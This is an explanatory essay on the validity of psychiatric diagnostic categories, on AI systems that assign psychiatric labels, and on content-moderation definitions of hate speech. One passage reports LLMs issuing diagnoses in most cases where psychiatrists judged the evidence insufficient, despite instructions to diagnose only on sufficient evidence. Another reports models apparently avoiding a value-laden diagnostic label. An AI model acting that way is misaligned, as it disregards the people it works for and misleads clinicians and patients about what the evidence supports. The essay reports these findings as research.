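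Spitzer explained the number five by saying that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much," as quoted by the psychiatrist Awais Aftab in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026).

Small differences in criteria can have large effects. Hyman cites research by Andrews and colleagues that compared diagnoses under ICD-10 and DSM-IV, the 1994 edition of the American manual. Concordance was 83% for a depressive episode, 64% for obsessive-compulsive disorder and only 35% for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Strict criteria also exclude people who need help. Clinicians give many of them a residual diagnosis of "not otherwise specified", and Hyman reports that such diagnoses may approach a majority among eating disorders, personality disorders and conditions on the autism spectrum.

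### Agreement in ordinary practice

DSM-III gets too much credit when this history is told, as it often is, as one in which psychiatrists solved the problem of reliability and neglected validity. Kendell and Jablensky say that explicit criteria dramatically improved agreement "at least in research settings in which structured interviews were used". In a structured interview, the clinician asks prescribed questions in a prescribed order, which few clinicians do in everyday work.

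Before publishing DSM-5 in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association ran field trials in which two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, a category that includes dementia, and 0.67 for PTSD. It was 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry.

To see what these values mean, suppose each clinician diagnosed a condition in 30% of patients. With a kappa of 0.28, when one clinician diagnosed the condition, the other would do so only about half the time. With a kappa of 0.67, the other would do so about 77% of the time, and with 0.78, about 85%.

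A list of criteria leaves plenty of room for such disagreement, because the clinician still has to decide whether a patient's distress is "clinically significant" and whether a strange belief is an obsession or a delusion. Hyman adds that patients may not recognise their symptoms, may hide them out of shame, or may tell two interviewers different things.

PTSD shows why it would be misleading to treat the field trials as evidence of validity. Clinicians using the DSM-5 criteria agreed fairly well about who had the disorder, but an earlier comparison found that the DSM-IV and ICD-10 criteria mostly identified different people. For major depression, clinicians agreed poorly, but the two manuals' criteria largely identified the same people. The comparison of manuals used older criteria and a different method, so the figures are not strictly comparable. They do suggest that agreement about how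 to apply a definition is separate from agreement between definitions.

### Natural boundaries and usefulness

Kendell and Jablensky thought psychiatrists had confused validity with usefulness. They proposed a strict test in which a diagnosis is valid only if it meets one of two conditions.

A diagnosis defined by its symptoms is valid only if a "zone of rarity" separates it from neighbouring diagnoses and from normality. If schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are separate entities, a plot of the severity of thousands of patients' psychotic symptoms against the severity of their mood symptoms should show most patients in two clusters, with few in between. If patients are spread evenly across the plot, any line between the diagnoses is arbitrary.

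If the diagnosis is defined by something more basic, such as an abnormal gene, that feature must differ clearly from what is found in similar conditions. Huntington's disease meets this requirement because the abnormal gene is either present or absent. Down's syndrome also meets it because intermediate cases, in which only some of a person's cells have the extra chromosome, are rare.

Kendell and Jablensky accepted that a diagnostic category could be shown to be valid before anyone knew its cause. Doctors could recognise children with Down's syndrome long before researchers discovered the extra chromosome in 1959, and a gap between its symptoms and those of other conditions might have shown that the category was valid. Kendell and Jablensky also left open the possibility that psychiatric disorders have natural boundaries. Most attempts to find them had failed, but researchers had rarely carried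 out suitable studies.

Usefulness is a much lower standard than validity: a diagnosis is useful if it provides substantial information about prognosis or treatment, or suggests testable ideas about causes. Kendell and Jablensky considered many psychiatric diagnoses invaluable by this standard. They thought that usefulness comes in degrees and depends on the setting, whereas a diagnosis is either valid everywhere or not valid at all. For example, the DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicts outcomes well, while a much broader definition is better for studying heredity. Both definitions can be useful, but at most one could be valid unless they picked out nearly the same people.

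The usefulness of a diagnosis also needs careful testing. As Kendell and Jablensky acknowledge, DSM-IV schizophrenia predicts a poor outcome largely because its definition already requires six months of illness. People who have been ill for six months are more likely to stay ill than people who have been ill for one month, whether or not six months marks a real boundary between disorders.

The philosopher Sam Fellowes objects that the test is too restrictive. In *A reappraisal of Kendell and Jablensky's account of validity* (2016), he argues that most things scientists study have several overlapping causes, which usually contribute to other things as well. Scientists still learn about them with simplified models. Fellowes also thinks that insisting on gaps between syndromes can reduce validity. A syndrome that covers many otherwise unrelated symptoms gives good reason to infer a common cause,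 but psychiatrists might have to remove some of those symptoms to separate it from its neighbours.

In *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification and the history of the DSM*, Tsou (2016) argues that schizophrenia and depression are already natural kinds, by which he means classes that share a set of stable biological mechanisms. If he is right, psychiatrists might be wrong to look for a gap between symptoms, since different mechanisms can produce similar symptoms. Kendell and Jablensky could accept such mechanisms as evidence under their second condition, but only once psychiatrists could define the disorders by them.

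Some of this dispute is about the word "valid". Spitzer called a diagnosis valid if it provided useful information beyond its own definition, which is roughly what Kendell and Jablensky meant by "useful". A diagnosis could also be valid for predicting relapse on Messick and Kane's account. Kendell and Jablensky wanted to keep the two words separate because "valid" sounds scientifically respectable even when it means little more than "useful". Their worry seems reasonable, since a patient who hears that a diagnosis is valid will probably assume that doctors have identified a distinct disease.

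A diagnostic threshold can be useful without marking a natural boundary. Doctors decide where high blood pressure begins by studying how the risk of heart disease rises with pressure. Hyman thinks psychiatrists could use the same method to set better thresholds for disorders such as depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They would need to measure how outcomes worsen as symptoms increase, then decide as a matter of policy when treatment is worthwhile.

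### Testing for kinds and degrees

Taxometric methods test whether a condition is a distinct category or the extreme end of a continuous trait. In one common procedure, researchers score people on two measures of a condition and rank them by the first. They cut the ranking at a series of points and, for each cut, calculate the difference in average score on the second measure between the people above and below it. If the sample contains two distinct groups, the difference is usually largest when the cut falls between them, so a graph of the results has a peak. If the trait is continuous, the graph tends to sag in the middle.

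In *Categories or dimensions*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies of autism, ADHD and language disorders. All five studies that tested ADHD as a disorder found a continuous trait, as did both studies of language impairment. All four that tested autism as a disorder found signs of a category, which would seem to validate the diagnosis.

However, all four autism studies had a flaw in how researchers assembled their samples. Because autism is fairly rare, a random sample contains few autistic people, so researchers often recruit diagnosed people separately and add them to a general sample. This can make a continuous trait look like two clusters, just as adding a basketball team to a school class would create a separate cluster of tall people.

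Toffalini and colleagues simulated how adding diagnosed people to a sample can make a continuous trait look like a category. They gave everyone a score on one continuous trait and assumed that the top 1% would receive a diagnosis. They then combined 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 who had the diagnosis. They used an index that runs from 0 for a continuous trait to 1 for a category. Across 1,000 repetitions, the median result was 0.88 and no result fell below 0.80. When they drew all 2,000 people from the general population, the median was 0.47, close to the inconclusive midpoint, so even a sound sample did not always give a clear answer.

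The same pattern appeared in the published research. Analyses found a category 64.5% of the time when the sample showed signs of such mixing, and 14.8% of the time when it probably did not. The least biased evidence that autism is a category came from a secondary analysis that included only unaffected siblings. Toffalini and colleagues therefore consider the question open for autism, but regard the evidence that ADHD is continuous as robust. They add that most taxometric studies of adult disorders have also favoured continuous traits.

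Toffalini and colleagues cite research in which impairment rose steadily with ADHD symptoms, without any sudden change that could mark the start of a disorder. This undermines the inference that a child just above the diagnostic threshold has a condition that a child just below it lacks. People with ADHD may still need treatment, and the severity of their difficulties and the likely benefit of support can justify a practical threshold.

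### Do criteria indicate a disorder or constitute it?

The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler has asked how diagnostic criteria relate to the disorder they are supposed to identify. They might be fallible signs of the disorder, as a cough and fever are of pneumonia. Or they might constitute it, so that having major depression simply means meeting the criteria for it.

If the criteria indicate depression, a patient with four symptoms might have it and a patient with five might not. If they constitute depression, a clinician who counts the symptoms correctly cannot be wrong about the diagnosis, so rule fidelity is the only kind of correctness. Many depressed people are also anxious, but anxiety is not one of the nine symptoms. This omission is harmless if the list only has to help clinicians recognise depression, but if the list defines depression, anxiety is no part of it.

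Kendler believes that diagnostic criteria should only indicate disorders, and that psychiatrists have too often treated the criteria as the disorders themselves. In *DSM Issues* (2014), he suggests adding biological tests to the manual if they can compete with the existing criteria on reliability and validity. This makes sense only if the criteria are indicators, because if having depression simply meant meeting the current criteria, no blood test could identify it better than those criteria do.

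In *Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, published in Psychiatric Times, Ronald Pies and Mark Ruffalo similarly argue that diagnostic criteria point to an underlying condition without fully defining it. They were replying to Jani Kajanoja and Jussi Valtonen, who hold that psychiatric diagnoses only redescribe symptoms and cannot explain them. On that view, saying that someone feels low because they have depression is circular, since feeling low is part of what "depression" means. Pies and Ruffalo call the link to an underlying condition a testable hypothesis, which evidence about families, the course of illness and response to treatment can support. They also note that nobody accuses neurologists of circular reasoning for diagnosing migraine from symptoms alone.

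Their answer works best for diagnoses that have such evidence. Pies and Ruffalo cite research in which a diagnosis of schizophrenia predicted patients' outcomes 13 years later. They also imagine a person with hallucinations and delusions alone on a desert island, who would suffer even with nobody there to diagnose them. This is a good reply to anyone who denies that serious mental illness exists, but it does not show that the current criteria set its boundary correctly, and Pies and Ruffalo do not claim that they do.

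### Reification and the missing symptoms of schizophrenia

Reification means treating a working category as if it existed independently of the people who classify. Hyman, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 1996 to 2001, saw reification affect research. He writes that most investigators understood that DSM-IV was provisional, but grant committees and journal editors almost always required its criteria. Many research groups looking for genes linked to mental illness collected only enough information to make a DSM diagnosis, so they could hardly discover that a different grouping fitted the genetics better.

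Treatment suffered too. Antipsychotic drugs reduce the hallucinations and delusions of schizophrenia, but many patients remain disabled, largely because of problems with working memory and the control of thought. By the late 1990s, Hyman's institute wanted drug companies to look for drugs to treat these cognitive problems, and researchers already had useful leads.

The criteria for schizophrenia in the diagnostic manual DSM-IV did not mention cognitive symptoms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regarded the manual as the consensus of the profession, so it held that it could not, on its own, recognise cognitive symptoms as something a new drug could be approved to treat. Officials, academics and companies had to hold a series of special meetings before the FDA would accept these symptoms.

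Clinicians could see the symptoms in their patients, but the omission persisted because each institution depended on the manual, whether or not anyone believed its criteria were perfect. It was sensible for the FDA to rely on an official consensus, and for drug companies not to develop a product that the agency might be unable to approve.

### The next manual and its critics

*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) summarises the proposals for the manual that the American Psychiatric Association published in January 2026. Clinicians would record a patient's circumstances and any relevant biological measures along with the diagnosis. They could choose a broad or a specific diagnosis, and would separately note symptoms, such as anxiety, that occur across many disorders. The association also proposes changing "Statistical" in the manual's title to "Scientific".

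Critics complain that the DSM puts reliability before validity. In *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*, the committee behind the proposals (Oquendo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "valid concern", but replies that researchers have yet to find the boundaries between disorders and that clinicians need something to use in the meantime. The committee found no alternative ready for adoption. It hopes that recording symptoms across disorders will discourage reification by reminding clinicians that patients' problems do not stop at diagnostic boundaries.

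Oquendo and colleagues also describe what can happen when a diagnosis does gain a firm biological basis. After researchers found the genetic basis of Rett syndrome, a rare developmental disorder, the editors of DSM-5 removed it from the manual's section on autism. Some American insurers then stopped paying to treat its psychiatric symptoms. The change reflected better knowledge of the disorder, but some patients lost coverage that had depended on the old classification.

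Ghaemi and Ruffalo argue in *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) that the DSM committee has avoided the main question of whether the diagnoses are real. By their count, DSM-III expanded a list of 14 valid diagnoses to 292, so 278 were invalid. This goes too far, because a diagnosis that nobody has validated might still turn out to be valid. But they are right that consistent definitions did not lead to validation on their own, although the editors of DSM-III had hoped they would. Researchers needed to test rival definitions, but funders and journals were encouraging them to use the official ones.

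Ruffalo's contributions to the defence and the criticism are fairly consistent. He thinks some diagnoses, such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, are well supported, and he wants the manual to rank diagnoses by the strength of their evidence. Ghaemi would prefer to replace the manual with criteria based on research. They also consider abolishing it and leaving clinicians to rely on textbooks and scientific studies. That would remove one source of reification, but psychiatrists who learned from different textbooks might again disagree as widely as Kendell's audiences did.

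Aftab makes the more modest proposal of keeping best guesses as preliminary thresholds, provided the manual explains where each one came from and whether a different threshold would serve some purposes better. Some explanations might be embarrassing. For example, clinicians can diagnose prolonged grief disorder in adults only after 12 months, and Aftab says the manual's writers reportedly chose a longer period than the research supported because they feared a public backlash.

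## What AI systems measure when they assign psychiatric labels

Developers already train AI systems to make psychiatric diagnoses, though psychiatrists have not settled these arguments. They usually collect data such as brain scans from people whom clinicians have diagnosed, train a model to predict the diagnoses, and test it on people whose data were not used in training. One such model distinguished the scans of people with major depression from those of healthy people with 79–83% accuracy.

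### The limit that training labels set

In *AI and mental health* (2024), Anna van Oosterzee argues that a model trained on clinicians' diagnoses can never be more valid than those diagnoses. Training rewards the model for giving the label that a clinician gave. If clinicians use "major depression" for people who need different treatments, the model will do so too. No one can check the model against a better standard, because the causes of most psychiatric disorders are unknown. High accuracy therefore shows that the model imitates clinicians well, but it isn't evidence that the category is valid.

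This is too pessimistic about clinicians' random errors. Suppose that clinicians apply the DSM definition of a disorder correctly to 80% of patients and make random mistakes about the rest. A model trained on thousands of their labels may learn the pattern behind the correct ones, because random mistakes follow no pattern. It could then apply the definition better than any single clinician. Even if it classified every patient correctly, its measured accuracy against the clinicians' labels would be only 80%. Van Oosterzee accepts that developers can reduce such errors by averaging several doctors' judgements or by rechecking each diagnosis after three months.

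Averaging many clinicians' diagnoses cannot correct a fault in the category itself. As van Oosterzee puts it, "It is not possible to 'clean' low validity." For example, a thousand clinicians who follow the DSM will all apply its six-month rule for schizophrenia, and a model trained on their diagnoses and on how long each patient has been ill will learn that rule.

A model could still, by luck, group patients better than its labels do. Suppose it is given only brain scans, and patients who have been ill for three months have the same kind of scan as patients who have been ill for years. If most people with such scans have the diagnosis, the model will give it to the three-month patients as well. Its developers would count these as errors, although the model might have found a real disease that the six-month rule splits. Van Oosterzee recognises that a model which found the true cause of a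 disorder could score worse for it. Her argument is strongest as a claim about evidence, namely that without a known cause or a later outcome to check against, nobody could tell such a discovery from an ordinary mistake.

### One interview, 880 raters

A clinic can give an LLM a conversation and ask it to fill in a depression questionnaire on the patient's behalf, without first training it on a set of diagnosed patients. But someone still has to choose the model, word the request and decide how to turn the answers into a score.

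In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (2026), Baihan Lin (who did not write *From Prompts to Constructs*) measured how much these choices matter. Lin used 189 interviews in which adults talked to an animated interviewer on a screen. Each adult had first completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about how often they had experienced eight symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Totals run from 0 to 24, and 10 or more is a positive screen, meaning the person may need further assessment. About 30% screened positive.

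Lin then built 880 raters by combining the following choices:

- 11 open models, the largest with about 21 billion parameters;
- the participant's words alone, or the whole conversation;
- five instructions, such as to fill in the questionnaire, to rate the person as an experienced psychiatrist would, or to count only symptoms that the person explicitly reported;
- four kinds of answer, namely a digit for each symptom, a letter for each symptom, the same letters in reverse order, or a single overall total;
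- two ways of scoring, which used either the model's most probable answer or an average of the possible answers weighted by their probabilities.

The raters were not unanimous about any participant. Half of them flagged one person as depressed even though that person's questionnaire total was 5, well below the cut-off.

Of the 880 raters, 540 were fairly accurate by a common standard, with an area under the curve (AUC) of at least 0.70. AUC is the probability that a rater gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who screened positive than to one who screened negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet two raters drawn at random from these 540 disagreed about whether to flag a participant 40% of the time, compared with 50% if they had each tossed a coin.

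Accurate raters can disagree this much because AUC measures only how well they rank people, while whether they flag someone also depends on how high the scores they give are. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, in their typical configurations, had almost the same AUC (0.81 and 0.80). For every 100 people, 30 of whom had screened positive, Qwen flagged 24 and missed 14 of the 30. Mistral flagged 80 and missed one, but 51 of its flags were wrong.

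Lin also calculated how much each source contributed to the variation in scores, using the 330 raters that added up separate symptom ratings and averaged over the possible answers. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation, and stable differences between patients explained 10.5%. Much of the rest came from interactions. For example, the effect of using digits rather than letters varied by model. Counting every component that involved patients raises their share to only 31%.

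Some of the choices changed what the model was supposed to measure. Telling it to count only explicitly reported symptoms lowered the share of people flagged by a median of 27 percentage points, which is reasonable for a stricter definition. But reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", also moved the share flagged by a median of 21 points, and in one case by 85, even though the definition and the patients stayed the same.

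Lin also looked at just 44 raters that a clinic might reasonably choose, with conventional instructions and answers in digits, and they still disagreed on 31% of participants. Disagreement fell to 12% among the 75 raters that had an AUC of at least 0.70 and correctly identified at least 70% of positive screens and at least 70% of negative ones. But a clinic could identify those raters only if it already had questionnaire results to check them against.

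The main findings held in 86 new interviews, where fairly accurate raters again disagreed on 40% of participants. The findings may not hold for the best current models, which are far larger than those in the study and can reason before they answer. Larger models in the study ranked people better but were no better at flagging the right number of them. Lin compares the results with Kendell's videotape experiment, but no clinicians rated these transcripts, so we can't tell from the study whether clinicians would have agreed with each other more than the models did.

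### Consistency, accuracy and recalibration

Internal consistency did not predict which raters were accurate. Most raters scored the eight symptoms very consistently, with a median coefficient of 0.91, but the correlation between this coefficient and AUC across raters was only 0.02. A model can score all eight symptoms from one general impression of a person, whether or not that impression is right.

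Reliability across wordings was much more informative. Raters whose scores changed little when Lin reworded the instruction tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.71. Reliability across runs had a similar correlation with accuracy, 0.76. This fits classical test theory, in which reliability limits how valid a measure can be. Instability across wordings is therefore a good warning that a rater may be inaccurate, but stability was less useful for choosing a good rater. Lin picked each model's most stable configuration across wordings, and in the new interviews these picks beat a plain default (the questionnaire's own wording with digit answers) for only five of the 11 models.

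Lin then tried to correct the raters by resetting their cut-offs. In each of 200 trials, Lin used the questionnaire results of 40 randomly chosen participants. Each rater with an AUC of at least 0.70 on those 40 got a new cut-off that flagged about the right share of them. On the remaining participants, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. The new interviews gave almost identical results.

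This is a large improvement from only 40 questionnaires, but 75% is not much higher than the roughly 70% a rater would get right by flagging nobody, since only 30% of people screened positive. A rater that flags 30% of people and is right about 75% of the time has a kappa of only about 0.4 with the questionnaire.

Recalibrating by linear regression instead reduced disagreement further, to 16%, but the typical rater then caught only 42% of the people who had screened positive. This would have been the better method if judged by agreement alone. A rule designed to catch at least 80% of positive screens caught 78% of them in the remaining participants, with 27% disagreement.

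Resetting a cut-off changes how many people a rater flags, but not whom it ranks highest. When Lin made fairly accurate raters select the same number of people, they still disagreed about 18% of participants. If a clinic had 30 appointments for 100 patients, two such raters would choose about 21 of the same patients, and each would choose about nine whom the other did not.

These accuracy figures all measure agreement with the PHQ-8, a symptom questionnaire based on the DSM's list for major depression. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model could predict how people fill in the questionnaire, not that depression is a valid category or that 10 is the right cut-off. The model's scores may also reflect something broader than depression, since they tracked the severity of post-traumatic stress about as closely. Lin could not separate the two because the depression and PTSD questionnaires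 had a correlation of 0.84 in this sample.

### When the answers are in the text

Other researchers have reported much better results for LLMs that assess depression, and some of the difference comes from how they tested the models. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) examines studies in which a model predicts a person's score on a diagnostic interview from their answers in that same interview. If someone says "yes" when asked whether they have trouble sleeping, the interviewer gives them a point for that symptom, and the model only has to recognise the "yes" to predict that point.

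Psychologists call it criterion contamination when the standard used to check a prediction comes partly from the same information as the prediction. This makes the prediction look more valid than it is. An examiner would make a similar mistake by letting a tutor read students' marked exam papers before testing whether the tutor could judge those students' ability.

Li and colleagues interviewed 110 people at a university twice in one visit. The first interview covered their life history, including education, relationships, health and plans for the future. The second asked ten questions based on the DSM criteria for depression, and the interviewer scored each symptom as present or absent. GPT-4 Turbo then predicted the symptoms from each transcript. Its total scores correlated with the interviewer's at 0.90 when it read the diagnostic interview and at 0.57 when it read the life history.

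The participants had also completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire similar to the PHQ-8 but with one more symptom. Predictions from the diagnostic interview lost their advantage when compared with this separate measure. Their correlation with it was 0.53, while predictions from the life history had a correlation of 0.55. Two other models gave similar results. The interviewer's own scores had a correlation of only 0.58 with the questionnaire, so even a model that reproduced them perfectly would have done little better.

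Li and colleagues conclude that the near-perfect figure measures reliability across raters, with the model acting as a second scorer of the interview. A second scorer can help, for example, to check whether interviewers score answers correctly. Li and colleagues regard the life-history result as evidence of validity, and a correlation of 0.57 is high for two such different sources. The model was much less accurate for individual symptoms. Only 37% of the symptoms that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from the life histories were present according to the diagnostic interview. The model often mistook past distress for a current symptom. In other cases the life history left out the relevant fact, as when one participant described healthy eating habits and later reported a change in appetite.

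A separate questionnaire removes only some of the contamination. The same people reported their symptoms in the interviews and the questionnaire on the same day, and both measures followed the DSM's list. Agreement between them supports the claim that the model detects what people report about those symptoms. Showing that the symptoms together form a disorder would require further evidence of the kind Robins and Guze called for.

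### Testing whether a model follows the manual

Criterion contamination is a problem for a test of validity, but a researcher who only wants to test rule fidelity, meaning whether a model can apply the DSM's rules, may deliberately build cases from those rules.

*MENTALBENCH* (2026) does this on a large scale. Its developers worked with experts to encode the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders, including required symptoms, minimum durations and the rules for choosing between similar diagnoses. One such rule separates schizoaffective disorder from major depression with psychotic symptoms by asking whether the psychotic symptoms continued for at least two weeks on their own. The developers then used three LLMs to write 24,750 imaginary cases of four types:

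1. a complete clinical summary with one correct diagnosis;
2. a patient's own incomplete and informal account, with one correct diagnosis;
3. an account that fits two diagnoses, because it omits the fact that would decide between them;
4. an account that includes the deciding fact, so that only one diagnosis remains.

For the last two types, the model had to choose one or more of four diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct only if it was exactly right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, all from 2025.

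| Model | Complete summary | Patient's account | Two diagnoses fit | One diagnosis remains | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 15.0 | 74.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 22.5 | 70.3 | 62.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9 | 88.2 | 35.2 | 59.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 90.2 | 83.1 | 48.0 | 27.4 | 44.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.9 | 84.1 | 52.5 | 9.2 | 36.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score of any model tested. The models were accurate on the criteria, but most were poor at recognising how many diagnoses the evidence supported. Claude and the other proprietary models tended to name one diagnosis when two were possible, while the open models tended to name two when the rules excluded one. All the models did well on the fourth type when told that there was exactly one answer, a hint that clinicians rarely have.

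Even a perfect score would show only that a system follows the DSM's rules, and real patients do not come with an answer derived from those rules. For *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), Presacan, Grama and colleagues had two psychiatrists read 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian hospital and decide whether each contained enough information for a diagnosis. When both thought it did, they chose the same diagnostic code 79.9% of the time and the same broad group of disorders 89.5% of the time. A third psychiatrist settled their disagreements.

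The researchers then told several LLMs to diagnose only when the evidence was sufficient. Most of the models still gave a diagnosis in more than 60% of the cases where the psychiatrists had judged the evidence insufficient. These models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are newer than those in the table, so the tendency to diagnose too early is not limited to older systems or invented cases.

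The name of a category can also affect whether a model uses it. In *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues gave 16 models and six clinicians the life stories of seven people, three with borderline personality disorder, three with narcissistic personality disorder and one with neither. Four clinicians with access to the patients had confirmed each diagnosis. The models recognised borderline personality disorder in 97.9% of attempts, but narcissistic personality disorder in 3.5%.

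Drożdż and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid the word "narcissistic" because it is value-laden. The models did better at rating the severity of the same patients' problems, with 41% of ratings correct compared with 22% for the clinicians. This fits the idea that the models detected the problems but avoided the label, although three patients are far too few to establish it. Agreement among the clinicians, who read only transcripts, was low (kappa = 0.11), so it would have been a poor standard for judging the models.

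### Authorised aids for diagnosing autism

Regulators have to decide what counts as a correct diagnosis before they can authorise a device that helps to make one. The FDA has authorised software from three companies to help clinicians diagnose autism in children. *K243558* (2025), a medical device database entry, lists Cognoa's Canvas Dx, first authorised in 2021 under another name; EarliTec's EarliPoint, first cleared in 2022; and Argus Cognitive's Neurora, cleared in October 2026. The FDA requires makers of such devices to test them against a reference method of diagnosis and to warn against using them as the sole basis for a diagnosis.

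Canvas Dx applies machine learning to a caregiver's questionnaire, a clinician's questionnaire and an analysis of videos of the child. According to the FDA's clearance summary (2025), Cognoa compared the device's results with the judgement of three clinical specialists. The device gave a definite answer for only 31.76% of children and returned "indeterminate" for the rest. The specialists agreed with about 81% of its positive results and 98% of its negative ones.

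The FDA has also approved a plan that lets Cognoa retrain the model and adjust its thresholds, provided the company tests each change. One aim is to give more children a definite result. A later version might therefore classify a child as autistic when the earlier one would have returned "indeterminate", even though neither the child nor the definition of autism has changed.

EarliTec's EarliPoint device tracks where a child looks while watching videos of social situations. Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026) reproduces the company's summary of trials that compared the device's results with expert clinicians' diagnoses. The company's analysis left out 252 of the 1,064 children because the clinicians were uncertain about them, and another 136 because their scores fell in the device's "borderline" range. Among the remaining 676, the device identified 80.2% of the autistic children and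 correctly ruled out autism in 81.3% of the others. If borderline results count as negative, those figures become 69.0% and 84.9%.

Both exclusions are defensible. Without a confident diagnosis there is no reference label, and a borderline result correctly indicates that more assessment is needed. But together they removed more than a third of the children, including those closest to the boundary of the category. The trials therefore show fairly good agreement with experts on the clearer cases, but provide little evidence about the children for whom a clinician might most want help.

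EarliTec also argued that children with borderline scores have a "distinct profile", because their likelihood of being autistic differed measurably from that of children with higher or lower scores. This inference is weak because almost any continuous score related to a diagnosis will show the same pattern when divided into three bands. Similarly, people of medium height are more likely to play basketball than short people and less likely than tall people.

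### Using AI to revise the categories

Besides applying existing categories, AI might help psychiatrists find better ones, because LLMs learn from a vast amount of writing about mental distress, much of it by people who were not thinking about the DSM.

Whitney Ringwald, Nicholas Eaton and colleagues tested this possibility in *Is the Structure of Psychopathology Encoded in Language?* (2026). They compared two ways of grouping symptoms. The traditional way is to ask many people about their symptoms and see which ones tend to occur together. The other uses LLMs to find which descriptions of symptoms are similar in meaning. According to the University of Minnesota's *Beyond Self-Reports*, the two methods generally produced similar groups. *Do societal concepts and experiences of psychopathology align?*, apparently an earlier version of the study, used a questionnaire covering 71 kinds of problem,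 which 780 people completed. The questionnaire was new, so the models could not have seen it in training. The LLMs' groups matched 77% of those in people's answers.

If this holds up, researchers could use LLMs to propose and compare classifications quickly, before spending years collecting patient data. The University of Cologne's *Artificial intelligence can improve psychiatric diagnosis* (2025) describes a related use, in which LLMs detected overlapping and redundant questions in clinical questionnaires. Neither use depends on a clinician's DSM label for each patient, so van Oosterzee's argument does not apply directly to either.

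The mismatches show why such proposals would need checking. The LLMs grouped insomnia with nightmares, presumably because both concern sleep, but the two fell into separate groups in people's answers. The earlier version describes 16 such mismatches, where the models seemed to rely on superficial similarity. Even the matches are ambiguous. People may write about symptoms together because the symptoms occur together. Or people filling in a questionnaire may give similar answers to questions that sound alike, in which case both methods would partly measure the meaning of words.

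*Language or Syndrome?* compared LLM representations of symptom descriptions with the answers of 985 people and found similar structures in both. But people's answers were more strongly related to their history of mental health problems than the LLM representations were, so the answers contained clinically relevant information that the wording of the questions alone did not supply.

Other researchers use LLMs to measure symptoms without assigning a DSM diagnosis. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026), Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues had six LLMs score 108 people on broad dimensions of psychological problems, using one-minute audio diaries that participants recorded daily for two weeks. Scoring people on dimensions avoids an arbitrary line between ill and well, but van Oosterzee points out that such dimensions are constructs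 too, and a model trained to reproduce them would also reproduce any faults they have.

She would rather train models to predict outcomes that people can later observe, such as a suicide attempt or whether a patient improves on a particular antidepressant. Developers could discover such a model's mistakes because the outcomes do not depend on how a psychiatrist classified the patient. The model might also provide evidence for new categories. If some patients with each of three diagnoses responded to the same drug and others did not, psychiatrists would have a reason to look for something the responders shared.

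## Hate speech, toxicity and other content moderation labels

Whether a post counts as hate speech depends on what a law or a platform's policy covers, and people disagree about what it ought to cover. Psychiatrists hope research will reveal what causes the disorders they name, but nobody expects to discover a hidden cause that makes a post hateful. Platforms still have to sort enormous numbers of posts, so they write a definition and use software to apply it.

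### From a worry to a deleted message

Suppose a company learns that new players are leaving its online game because other players insult them. The company can turn this concern into a label and an action in six steps, and at each step it could reasonably choose differently.

| Step | What the company does | What it could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aims to stop insults from driving players away | Aim to protect minorities from hatred, whether or not anyone leaves |
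| Written policy | Bans insults that disrupt the game | Ban only attacks on race, religion, sex and similar traits |
| Examples | Lists "you are awful at this" as toxic | List it as ordinary banter |
| Score | Asks an LLM how likely a message is to break the policy | Train a small classifier on its moderators' past decisions |
| Cut-off | Acts on scores above 0.5 | Act on scores above 0.7 |
| Action | Deletes the message | Warn the sender, or ask a human moderator to look |

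The message in the third row comes from *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026). They point out that it might meet a gaming company's definition of toxicity but not a definition of hate speech, because it does not attack anyone's identity.

Choosing a cut-off involves a judgement about which mistakes matter. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages are abusive. A cut-off of 0.5 might catch 45 of them and delete 40 harmless messages, while a cut-off of 0.7 might catch 30 and delete 10 harmless ones. To choose between them, the company has to decide how many harmless messages it would delete to remove one more abusive one, and studying the messages more closely will not settle that. The answer also depends on the penalty, because 40 mistakes might be acceptable if each leads to a warning but not if each leads to a permanent ban.

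### Two definitions and one post

Consider a post that reads, "Belgians are lazy, and I wouldn't want one living next door."

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that constitutes "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". The post probably falls outside this description, because its writer expresses a dislike of Belgians without urging anyone to do anything. If it read "Nobody should rent to Belgians", it would call for discrimination, and the case for prohibiting it would be much stronger.

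OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, a tool that platforms can use to screen posts, defines hate more broadly. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that its hate category covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on grounds that include nationality, gender and disability. The post about Belgians very likely qualifies, since expressing hate is enough. If the post were about women, OpenAI's definition would still apply, but Article 20 would not, because it does not cover hatred based on sex.

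Both definitions can be reasonable, because they lead to different actions. A state that prohibits speech can fine or imprison the speaker, while a platform usually deletes a post or closes an account.

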